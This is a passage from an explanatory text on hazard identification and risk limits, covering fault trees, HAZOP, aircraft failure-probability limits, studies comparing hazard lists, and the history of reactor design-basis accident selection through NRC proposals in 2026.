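For rare events, the probability at an OR gate is close to the sum of its inputs, so each branch has a probability of about 0.011. It is tempting to multiply the two branches, which gives 0.000121, or about one burst tank in 8,000 heaters each year. This is wrong because scale appears in both branches, and if it has happened in one it has happened in the other. Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, deals with the repetition. Writing "or" as a plus sign and "and" as multiplication,

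$$(T + S)(V + S) = S + TV$$

The probability is therefore about $0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0011$, or one tank in 900, which is nine times the first answer.

The right-hand side is also a list. It contains the smallest sets of failures that can burst the tank, which engineers call minimal cut sets. There are two here: scale alone, and failure of both the thermostat and the valve. A designer can see from them that a valve twice as reliable would reduce the risk by less than 5%, whereas preventing scale would remove about nine-tenths of it.

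Such a calculation is only as good as the tree. An analyst who has never heard of scale will leave it out and get an answer of one in 10,000, and the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake. Wellock writes that, because data were scarce and unforeseen mishaps were possible, early users in the nuclear industry trusted fault trees only to compare one version of a design with another. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, objected that probability methods did not yet give adequate assurance that analysts had considered every way a reactor could fail. (Reactor analysts later combined fault trees with event trees, which trace what follows an initiating event as each barrier works or fails.)

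### HAZOP on a cooling-water line

A chemical plant can be dangerous even when every part works, because a pipe may carry too little, too much or the wrong thing. Engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s to find such deviations. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, calls it probably the most widely used technique for identifying hazards in the process industries. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) place the study at the design stage, when engineers can still change the drawings cheaply.

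A team that includes designers and operators goes through the drawings line by line. For each section of pipe, it writes down what the designers intend to happen there. It then combines a quantity, such as flow, with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "less", "more" and "reverse". If a combination could occur, the team records the cause, the consequence, any existing safeguard, and the action it recommends.

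A batch reactor is a vessel that makes one load of product at a time. In this example, the reaction gives off heat, and operators add one ingredient slowly over several hours. Cooling water comes from a supply main, passes through a strainer and a control valve, flows through a jacket around the vessel and leaves by a return main that other reactors share. A controller adjusts the valve using readings from a temperature sensor in the vessel. The same sensor sets off an alarm if the vessel gets too hot, and a relief valve on the vessel opens if the pressure gets too high. The intention is that enough water flows through the jacket, from supply to return, to keep the vessel at a steady temperature while the operators add the ingredient.

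| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The supply pump stops, or the sensor reads too low and the controller shuts the valve | The vessel heats up, the reaction speeds up and the pressure may burst the vessel | Alarm (silent if the sensor reads too low); relief valve | Fit a second, separate sensor that stops the feed at high temperature; check that the relief valve can cope with a runaway reaction |
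| Less flow | Dirt partly blocks the strainer | The controller opens the valve wider, which hides the blockage until the valve can open no further; then the vessel heats up | Alarm, but only at a late stage; relief valve | Fit a flow meter with a low-flow alarm; clean the strainer between batches |
| More flow | The control valve sticks open, or the sensor reads too high | The vessel gets too cold, the reaction slows and unused ingredient builds up; if the vessel warms again, the ingredient may react all at once | Relief valve only | Make the second sensor stop the feed at low temperature too |
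| Reverse flow | Pressure fails in the supply main while other reactors keep the return main under pressure | Warm water runs backwards through the jacket and cools the vessel poorly; if the jacket wall leaks, chemicals may reach the supply main | Alarm and relief valve, but nothing against contamination | Fit a non-return valve in the supply line |

The row for "more flow" best shows why the method is useful. Few people asked to imagine a cooling accident would think of too much cooling, and the alarm in this design protects only against overheating. The team finds the problem because it has to apply "more" to the flow as well as "no" and "less". The first row shows that a single wrong reading can both cause overheating and keep the alarm from sounding, because the controller and the alarm share one sensor.

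The team then tries the remaining guide words. "Other than" might prompt someone to ask what happens if steam enters the jacket instead of water. The team moves on to temperature and pressure in the same line, and then to the next line. For a batch process, the UK Ministry of Defence describes going through the guide words again at each step of the recipe, because the same deviation can matter at one step and not at another. Losing the cooling water is harmless while the operators are loading cold ingredients that don't yet react, but two hours into the feed it could destroy the vessel.

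The review produces a worksheet of deviations and actions, which an organisation can copy into a hazard log. The quality of the worksheet depends heavily on the team. Feltoe puts the main responsibility on the leader, though he adds that weaknesses in the organisation can also spoil a review. The guide word "more" only prompts the team to ask what happens when there is too much cooling, but somebody on the team has to know that unused ingredient can accumulate and then react.

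### Aircraft functions and the one-in-a-billion limit

Aircraft designers can begin a functional hazard assessment before they have the pipe drawings needed for a HAZOP or the parts list needed for FMEA, because the assessment starts from what the aircraft must do. ASTM (2024), a standards organisation, requires the analyst to assess each function of the aircraft and its systems, then identify and classify the associated failure conditions.

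One function of a jet engine is to reverse its thrust to slow the aeroplane after landing. The analyst asks what happens if the crew can't reverse the thrust, and what happens if the reverser deploys when it shouldn't. Without reverse thrust, the crew can usually stop with the wheel brakes. If the reverser deploys in flight, they may lose control. The analyst considers these effects before anyone knows which valve or wire might cause them.

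The more severe the effect, the rarer the condition must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines five severity classes and a set of verbal probability terms. Certification engineers attach numbers to these terms. The limits in the table are average probabilities per flight hour.

| Class | Effect | Allowed probability | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
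| No safety effect | At most inconvenience | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000, as a guide |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
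| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The scheme works only if the analyst correctly judges the effect of a failure. Boeing and the FAA had believed that the pilots of a 767 could keep control if a thrust reverser deployed in flight. On 26 May 1991 one deployed on a Lauda Air 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died.

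Engineers derived the one-in-a-billion limit from accident statistics and an assumption. *AMJ 25.1309*, advisory material for European aircraft certification, begins with the historical record of roughly one serious accident in every million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of those accidents were attributable to failure conditions, according to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company. That leaves one in 10 million hours for all the aeroplane's systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the last step, which is to assume that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and to share the allowance equally among them:

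$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The limit for each entry therefore depends on a round-number guess about the length of the list. If an aeroplane had 500 catastrophic failure conditions and each only just met the limit, system failures would cause an accident every 2 million hours instead of every 10 million. The limits also do not cover any condition that the analyst overlooks.

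The FAA describes an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the whole life of all aeroplanes of one type. Suppose that 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total. A single condition at the limit then has about a 6% chance of occurring, which fits the description fairly well. A hundred such conditions would together cause about six accidents, and passengers' safety depends on this total.

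A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers can't verify the limit by testing. Instead, they make each catastrophic condition the top event of a fault tree and calculate its probability. Two independent computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But the FAA doesn't let designers rely on this calculation alone. They must also assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The agency treats several failures as one unless the designer can show that they are independent, so two computers that the same software error could stop count as one.

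The FAA first assigned numerical probabilities to system failures in September 1982. It meant them to supplement engineering judgment, and its current guidance keeps that position. For some equipment, such as emergency exits and lighting, the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of probabilities, because it could not define suitable scenarios for the many circumstances in which passengers may have to evacuate an aeroplane.

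### How much the analysts missed

Nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check an analysis against, so researchers have compared analyses with one another or with reported accidents and incidents.

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) studied two contractors competing to supply equipment for a British military vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. They spent almost the same time on the early safety work, 344 and 350 hours. Independent auditors matched the two lists of hazards halfway through the assessment and again at the end, and the second auditor did not see the first auditor's results.

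Hospitals have provided two more comparisons. In 2009 two teams in the same English hospital trust separately used FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods at a London service for patients on the anticoagulant warfarin. One group of five staff spent six hours on a hospital version of FMEA, and a similar group spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step of the work went wrong.

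| Comparison | Hazards listed | On both lists | Share of the other list that each found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, halfway | 46 and 40 | 22 | 55% and 48% |
| Contractors, at the end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 85% and 88% |
| Hospital antibiotic teams | 50 and 50 | 17 | 34% and 34% |
| Warfarin service, FMEA and SWIFT | 72 and 61 | About 23 | 37% and 32% |

The contractors had by far the best final result, and they were professional safety analysts with months to revise their lists. Even so, halfway through, one had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, neither of which is obscure. The warfarin service's staff had never used these methods before, and nine of the ten wanted more time. But hospitals that use FMEA often have to rely on people like them, so the lower figures are realistic there.

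Some of the disagreement comes from wording. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals, and somebody had to decide whether these matched. The figures in the last row count a partial match as half. But wording can't account for all of the gap. The FMEA group at the warfarin service gave 12 hazards its highest risk rating and marked them for further analysis. Seven of these had no counterpart on the SWIFT list, including the chance that a patient leaves without understanding a new dose.

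The two contractors sometimes agreed that a hazard existed but disagreed about its severity. Of the 35 hazards that both listed at the end, they gave 23 the same severity. In two cases one contractor wrote "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". There was often a good reason for the difference, such as a design that used more toxic materials, but finding it took further investigation.

Two overlapping lists can also give an estimate of what both missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch some, tag them, release them and see how many of the next catch have tags. If one team lists $N_1$ hazards, another lists $N_2$, and $N_{12}$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

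$$N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}$$

For the contractors at the end, this gives $40 \times 41 / 35$, or about 47 hazards, of which they had found 46 between them. Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula and estimated 190 risks at the warfarin service, of which the two groups together had found about 110.

Both estimates are probably too low. Caseley and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the two searches are independent and every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 50 are obvious and 50 are hard to see. Each team finds all the obvious ones and 10 of the hard ones, and by chance two of those 10 are the same. Each list then has 60 hazards, 52 of them shared, and the formula gives a total of 69. Together the teams have found 68, so they would think they had nearly finished, although they had missed 32.

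Comparing an analysis with real incidents avoids this difficulty, because an incident counts whether or not analysts would have found it easy to foresee. Shebl and colleagues collected 22 reports involving the two antibiotics from the hospital trust's database. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, an ordinary failure and the most common kind of report, but neither team had listed it. The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident.

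The Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas had already run tests of this kind in industry. Caseley and colleagues cite results from the 1980s in which HAZOP, for hazards within its intended scope, identified 89% of those found by at least one method in the experiment, but only 71% of those in accident reports. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) used 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 from an accident database. They judged that analysts using HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified 55% of the contributing causes overall, including 66% of physical causes, 49% of human causes and 33% of causes in management and information flow. Because Suokas and Pyy already knew the causes, hindsight may have led them to overestimate the methods.

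The pattern across the three kinds of cause is what one would expect from the worksheets. A HAZOP team has a guide word for too little flow but none for an understaffed maintenance department. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the process were among the causes that Suokas and Pyy found hardest to identify. (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the 2000s, starts from unsafe control of a system rather than from failed parts, partly to catch such cases.) Experience doesn't reliably make up for gaps in the worksheets. In one of Suokas's studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

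Since no method can guarantee a complete list, *Design Basis Accidents* recommends combining a top-down search with a bottom-up one. If the analyst knows the design well, the resulting list should cover "most possible events". The gain from combining can be large. Two independent searches that each find 70% of the hazards will together find

$$1 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 91\%$$

The gain is smaller if both searches miss the same hazards, as happened at the warfarin service. Investigations of past incidents there had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both new lists. Both groups had worked from the same diagram of tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. Running a third method on that diagram would probably not have helped.

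So using different sources of information matters more than using methods with different names. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several forward-looking analyses with incident investigations and other records of what has gone wrong. Suokas and Pyy had likewise advised plants to collect operating experience systematically. Many organisations still use only one method. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single technique.

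## Choosing reactor accidents by frequency, 1966 to 2026

A systematic search finds far more accidents than engineers can design a plant to withstand, so someone has to decide which to leave out. Until the mid-1960s, American reactor reviewers mostly asked whether an accident was credible, but over the next sixty years they increasingly asked how often it would happen. Frequency is a more precise test, but estimates of it have been least reliable for the rarest and worst accidents.

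### The molten core

In 1966 the AEC was reviewing two large reactors, one from General Electric at Dresden, Illinois, and one from Westinghouse at Indian Point, New York. Wellock recounts that during these reviews experts realised a melting core in a reactor that large might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment building. Engineers still call this problem the China syndrome, after a joke that the molten mass would keep going to China.

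Reviewers had counted on the containment to hold in any accident, so that even the worst one would hurt nobody outside. Now it appeared that one failure, the loss of emergency cooling, could destroy both the core and the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that the industry could no longer call the damage described in WASH-740 impossible and had to argue instead that such an accident was too improbable to make reactors unsafe.

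Some members of the AEC's advisory committee wanted stronger containments and a greater variety of safety systems. General Electric wanted to make the emergency cooling so dependable that containment designers could assume it worked. Robert Richards, a General Electric executive, complained of an "almost mystical belief" in the containment. Clifford Beck of the AEC replied that the company had missed the value of independent lines of defence that differ in nature and purpose.

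The AEC refused to trade containment for better cooling, but it moved some way towards the industry's position. Its 1965 draft of general design criteria had required the containment to survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" in that case, and added many requirements for backup equipment. The agency also shifted its research from molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade organisation, saw no need to study extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

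### Reactors that fail to shut down

The next dispute was about reactors failing to shut down after a disturbance. Every year or so, something such as the loss of the pumps that supply a reactor with water forces it to shut down quickly. Engineers call the disturbance a transient and the rapid shutdown a scram. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, argued that an anticipated transient without scram was much more likely than people had thought. He estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were needed. If the United States built 1,000 reactors and each had one transient a year, about one reactor a year would fail to shut down.

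General Electric calculated a probability of $2.4 \times 10^{-15}$, or about one in 400 trillion. At that rate, the same 1,000 reactors would have one failure in roughly 400 billion years. The AEC's staff used one in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense", and other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

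Multiplying the failure rates of several devices can give a number as small as General Electric's, but the result is valid only if no single cause can disable them all at once. Epler's estimate included such causes, for example an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

The argument led the AEC's staff to write down an informal target for the first time. A major accident should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, and any one type of accident should account for at most a tenth of that frequency. Operating experience could not verify these figures, just as it could not verify the guesses in WASH-740.

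Experience, however, settled the argument with General Electric. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go in fully at one of the company's reactors at Browns Ferry, Alabama. In February 1983, faulty circuit breakers caused the automatic shutdown to fail twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over from the AEC in 1975, required plants to install particular backup equipment. It did not make failure of the automatic shutdown part of the design basis, which would have required conservative assumptions.

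### Farmer's curve

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, proposed a way to avoid deciding whether each accident was credible. Analysts would estimate the frequency and consequences of a whole range of accidents and plot them on a graph. He measured consequences by the release of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid. A curve on the graph marked the limit, and a design was acceptable if its accidents fell below it.

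A simple limit of this kind has the form

$$f \le \frac{k}{C^a}$$

where $f$ is the frequency of an accident, $C$ is the size of its release, and $k$ and $a$ are constants that the regulator chooses. If $a = 1$, a release ten times larger must be ten times rarer, so the permitted harm per year is the same for large accidents as for small ones. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, and he bent his curve to make the large ones rarer still. If $a = 1.5$, for example, a release ten times larger must be about 32 times rarer.

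The curve improved on the sharp division between credible and incredible accidents by replacing it with a sliding scale. But like the limits for aircraft failures, it applied to each accident separately, so a design would pass whether it had five kinds of accident just below the curve or 50. Analysts also needed to know an accident's frequency to place it on the graph, and nobody knew the frequencies of the worst accidents.

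### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC tried to supply those frequencies in the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. Its motives were partly political, as antinuclear groups were demanding the unpublished update to WASH-740 and agency leaders hoped that a study with probabilities would "bury" the older one. AEC commissioner James Ramey feared the opposite and said he was against the study if it showed even one death. The AEC first planned to use a few staff and spend about $200,000, but it eventually employed nearly 60 experts and spent several million dollars.

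The study's main innovation was to join event trees to fault trees. An event tree branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works, and a fault tree gives the probability that it fails. Multiplying along a path gives its frequency, and adding the frequencies of paths that end the same way gives the frequency of that outcome. The table follows one path for two sizes of pipe break, using invented numbers.

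| Step | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe breaks | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| Emergency cooling fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Result: the core melts | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
| Containment then fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Result: a large release | Once in 1 million years | Once in 10 million years |

The small break is much less dramatic than the large one but adds ten times as much to the risk. Even if the emergency cooling were five times as likely to fail after a large break, the small break would still add twice as much.

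Rasmussen's team found much the same with real data. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million a year for a core melt with serious health consequences. The team's August 1974 draft put the frequency of any core melt at one in 17,000 reactor-years, nearly 60 times the one-in-a-million figure many experts had assumed. Most of the risk came from small breaks, human error and shared causes, and little came from the standard design basis accidents or a burst pressure vessel. The team still expected most accidents to have minor consequences.

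After the final version of the study was published in 1975, critics attacked it fiercely for gaps in the data, errors in the calculations and limited peer review. They also disliked the executive summary, which compared the risk from reactors with the risk from aeroplanes. The risk from aeroplanes could be calculated from past crashes, whereas the figures for reactors were very uncertain. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable.

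### Three Mile Island

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds and rising pressure opened a relief valve at the top of the cooling system, both as intended. But the valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it.

The operators took a control room light to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut the flow back because an instrument suggested that the system was too full. They did not stop the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and people nearby received only small doses of radiation.

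Designers already had to consider small leaks, and the emergency cooling could have coped with this one. They had not planned for operators who misread the leak and turned the cooling down. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny criticised the industry for concentrating on large breaks, which happen so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with them. Small breaks develop slowly, so people have time to help or to make things worse. WASH-1400 had identified small breaks and human error as leading risks, which restored much of its reputation.

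The accident also changed how operators use lists. Before 1979, operators generally had to identify the accident they were facing and then follow the emergency procedure for it. If they chose the wrong accident, or if the accident wasn't on the list, the procedure could mislead them. Plants then adopted procedures based on symptoms. An operator who sees the core losing cooling now tries to restore cooling without first diagnosing the cause.

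### Station blackout and Fukushima

A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it shuts down. It normally draws power from the grid and has diesel generators as backup. The loss of both, called a station blackout, was outside the original design basis because it required several failures at once. Risk studies and operating experience suggested that it deserved more attention. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to show that it could survive a blackout for a set time, usually four or eight hours, and then recover.

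On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its diesel generators started. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. The plant's original designers had assumed a tsunami 3.1 metres high. Its owner, TEPCO, had raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and about 6 metres in 2009. The water reached up to about 15 metres above sea level, while the ground around the four worst-affected reactors was at 10 metres.

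Seawater flooded generators, switchgear and batteries, and only one of the 13 diesel generators could still supply power. Some of the reactors had no outside power for more than a week, and three cores melted.

Fukushima Daiichi's designers had tsunamis on their list but assumed too low a height, and the height determined whether the backup power would survive. A better search for types of hazard would not have caught this mistake. In 2008 TEPCO obtained a trial calculation that gave a tsunami of 15.7 metres, but it commissioned further study before building any new defences.

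Regulators responded partly by correcting the sizes of the events on their lists. American plants recalculated the floods and earthquakes they might face, and Japan required each plant to prepare for the largest tsunami that analysts could derive for its site. But in 2012 the NRC also ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, whatever its cause. Plants bought portable pumps and generators, stored them on site, and arranged for more from two national depots. The NRC made these measures permanent by rule in 2019, although a majority of its commissioners removed a requirement that the equipment withstand the recalculated floods and earthquakes.

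The operating record since the first power reactors allows a rough check of the old estimates. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had three accidents with extensive core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the WASH-1400 rate of one in 17,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 1.2 such accidents, and the chance of three or more would be about 12%. At one in a million per reactor-year, that chance would be about one in 750,000. The check is rough because Chernobyl's design was very different from the two American reactors studied in WASH-1400, which also did not cover tsunamis in any detail. It is still strong evidence against applying the one-in-a-million figure to the world's reactors as a whole.

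### A present-day list

GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.2* (2025) shows how a reactor maker now compiles its list of events. The BWRX-300 is a small boiling-water reactor that the company has submitted to British regulators. The company's analysts look for ways that each function could fail and each operator could err, then group the resulting events by their effect on the plant, such as higher pressure or less coolant. Within each group, they sort the events into three classes by expected frequency.

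| Class | Frequency per reactor-year | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | More than 1 in 100 | The turbine trips; the plant loses its grid connection; one main steam valve closes |
| Design basis accident | 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 | All the feedwater heaters fail together; the turbine valves shut and the first line of protection fails |
| Design extension condition | Less than 1 in 100,000 | The turbine trips and the hydraulic system fails to insert the control rods |

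The last example is Epler's transient without scram, which is now regularly included in the list. If the scram fails, a backup motor can still drive the rods in, but more slowly.

The analysts study in detail only the worst event in each group and class, reasoning that a plant able to cope with it can cope with the rest. In the group for falling coolant temperature, for example, the worst common event is a loss of heating for the water entering the reactor. Colder water contains fewer steam bubbles, which increases the power. There is no matching group for rising temperature because warmer incoming water reduces the power.

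This saves a great deal of work, but it depends on the analysts choosing the right event. They also choose among events that begin at full power, which they expect to be the most severe. GE Hitachi's companion chapter, *Deterministic Safety Analysis*, so far covers those events and one fuel-handling accident.

An event can move to a rarer class when the analyst adds a failure. The company sets a target for each line of protection. The first may fail once in 100 demands, the main safety systems once in 10,000, and a further backup once in 1,000. Suppose that the turbine trips once in ten years. A trip followed by failure of the first line should then happen once in 1,000 years, which is a design basis accident. If the main safety systems also fail, the frequency drops to

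$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ per year}$$

and the sequence becomes a design extension condition. At this stage the failure figures are requirements that the equipment must later meet. As the design matures, the company replaces early judgments about frequency with results from its full risk assessment, which can also add complicated sequences that the first search missed.

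Some events are classified regardless of the frequency limits. GE Hitachi keeps loss-of-coolant accidents in the design basis even when they are rarer than one in 100,000, because American regulations require it. Citing industry precedent, the company treats a digital fault that disables the main safety systems as a design extension condition, even though it estimates that the fault is frequent enough to be a design basis accident.

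The first exception is cautious and costs some money. The second is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a software fault is the kind of shared cause that made past estimates too optimistic. In the United States, the NRC's staff have likewise regarded digital common-cause failures as beyond the design basis since 1993.

### How a shared cause moves an event

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, set out a more general method for reactors of any type in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), which engineers usually call NEI 18-04. The NRC endorsed the method in 2020. Analysts estimate the frequency of whole sequences, from the initiating event to the outcome, and sort the sequences into three bands by frequency.

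| Band in NEI 18-04 | Frequency per plant-year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more |
| Design basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Beyond design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million |

The boundaries between event categories are conventions. GE Hitachi classifies a sequence expected once in 30,000 years as a design basis accident, while NEI classifies it as beyond the design basis.

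Here is an example. A plant loses its grid connection once in 100 years, and tests show that its backup power fails once in 1,000 demands. The frequency of losing both is

$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-5} \text{ per year}$$

This is one in 100,000, which is beyond the design basis. Then an analyst discovers that about one grid failure in 50 comes from a storm that also floods the backup generators. The chance that backup power fails when the plant needs it is now about $2 \times 10^{-2}$, and

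$$10^{-2} \times 2 \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per year}$$

This is one in 5,000, which is inside the design basis. The plant has not changed, and its backup generators would still pass their tests in dry conditions. But the designer must now show that the plant can survive the accident using only safety-related equipment, which has to meet the strictest standards of manufacture and testing.

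NEI 18-04 offers some protection against this kind of mistake by requiring the analyst to assess a sequence in both bands if the uncertainty range around its frequency crosses a boundary. This helps when the analyst knows about a shared cause but can't measure it well, but not when nobody has thought of the cause, because the stated range will then be too narrow as well.

The method also includes a target derived from Farmer's curve. It allows a dose of 1 rem at the site boundary for a sequence of events that happens once in 100 years, and 25 rem for one that happens once in 10,000 years.

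### Part 53 and the proposal of 2026

Most American reactor rules were developed around large plants cooled by ordinary water, and their lists of accidents fit other designs poorly. For example, a reactor cooled by molten salt at low pressure can't lose its coolant in the way the pipe-break rule describes. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, an optional set of rules for reactors of any type. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* describes how designers identify initiating events, trace the sequences that could follow, and use the results to select the events for the licence.

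In July 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed revising the older rules too. An executive order of May 2025 had required the commission to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The main definitions in the older rules use the term "design basis event" to decide which equipment counts as safety-related, but don't define it. Reviewers have traditionally relied on a list in the commission's review manual, written for large water-cooled plants.

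The proposal would define both design basis and beyond design basis events. The thresholds and qualitative criteria for sorting events would be in draft guidance, DG-1454, so an applicant could argue for a different approach without asking for an exemption. The definitions would be optional for existing plants and mandatory for new applications under the older rules starting 180 days after a final rule took effect.

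Designers already use thresholds like these for weather. In the central United States, a new plant must withstand tornado winds of 230 miles per hour, a speed the NRC expects at any one site about once in 10 million years.

Under the proposal, analysts would sort events by the frequency of the initiating event alone, whereas NEI 18-04 uses the frequency of the whole sequence. NRC staff explain that sorting by sequence would usually need a full risk assessment, which the older rules don't require of every applicant. In the storm example, losing the grid once in 100 years would have the same classification whether backup power failed once in 1,000 demands or once in 50. Sorting by initiating event would be simpler and harder to manipulate, but discovering the shared cause would not change the event's classification. Another rule would have to cover the combined failure, as the station-blackout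 rule does now.

The staff cite blackouts and transients without scram as evidence that a plant can handle such events adequately without the full design basis treatment. The special rules for both would stay. But the staff acknowledge that applicants could drop some other events altogether if no regulation names them and the analysis finds them not credible.

For very rare events, "data-backed" has to mean calculated rather than counted, with all the difficulties that Epler and Rasmussen met.

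The proposal would also change the rules for the largest pipe breaks. Plant operators could choose an alternative rule with a "transition break size", set so that larger breaks are expected to happen no more than once in 100,000 years. They would still have to show that they could cool the core after a larger break, but could count on some equipment that is not safety-related. In return, they would inspect the welds most likely to deteriorate on the largest pipes.

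The staff noticed that a break that happens at most once in 100,000 years can add no more than one core melt in 100,000 years, even at a plant with no protection against it. That is roughly the increase defined as "small" in existing guidance, so a plant could remove the protection entirely and still meet that limit. The staff therefore propose to allow only "very small" increases.

When the NRC consulted on an earlier version of the rule, industry groups including NEI and Westinghouse supported moving the largest breaks beyond the design basis. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, opposed any approach that let fuel fragments escape from burst fuel rods during an accident. The new rule has to address this effect of large breaks.

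The size of the package has made it hard to review. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that favours nuclear power, cited its "enormous breadth" and 507 pages in *Request for an Extension of Comment Period* (2026). The alliance was broadly supportive in September, but its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* asked for guardrails to protect the public, and for the NRC to publish its staff's advice and its commissioners' votes.

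Comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and the rule was still a proposal in early September. In July, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said he wanted the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, as POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported.

For the smallest reactors, the NRC has gone back to the idea of a single worst accident. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes a separate 2026 proposal that would require an applicant to show that an accident would give a person at the site boundary no more than 1 rem. The applicant could assume a deliberately pessimistic accident or a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. In comments on the proposal, the California Attorney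 General objected that the NRC was handing industry its central task of setting objective safety standards, and asked the agency to specify technical limits for each type of fuel and design.

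## Keeping hazard lists current, 1974 to 2026

A hazard analysis describes a plant as it was when the analysts finished. Over the following decades, staff replace parts, change suppliers and find quicker ways to work, and any of these changes can allow an accident that is not on the list. In Britain in 1974, no general rule required a chemical company to analyse a change before making it.

### Flixborough and Seveso

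The Nypro works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, made a raw material for nylon. In one section, hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed under pressure through a row of six reactors. On 27 March 1974 staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning a manager saw a crack about six feet long. The court of inquiry described what followed in *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975).

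The managers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. They regarded the pipe as routine plumbing. The works engineer had left, and nobody on the site had the qualifications and authority to deal with a new kind of mechanical engineering problem.

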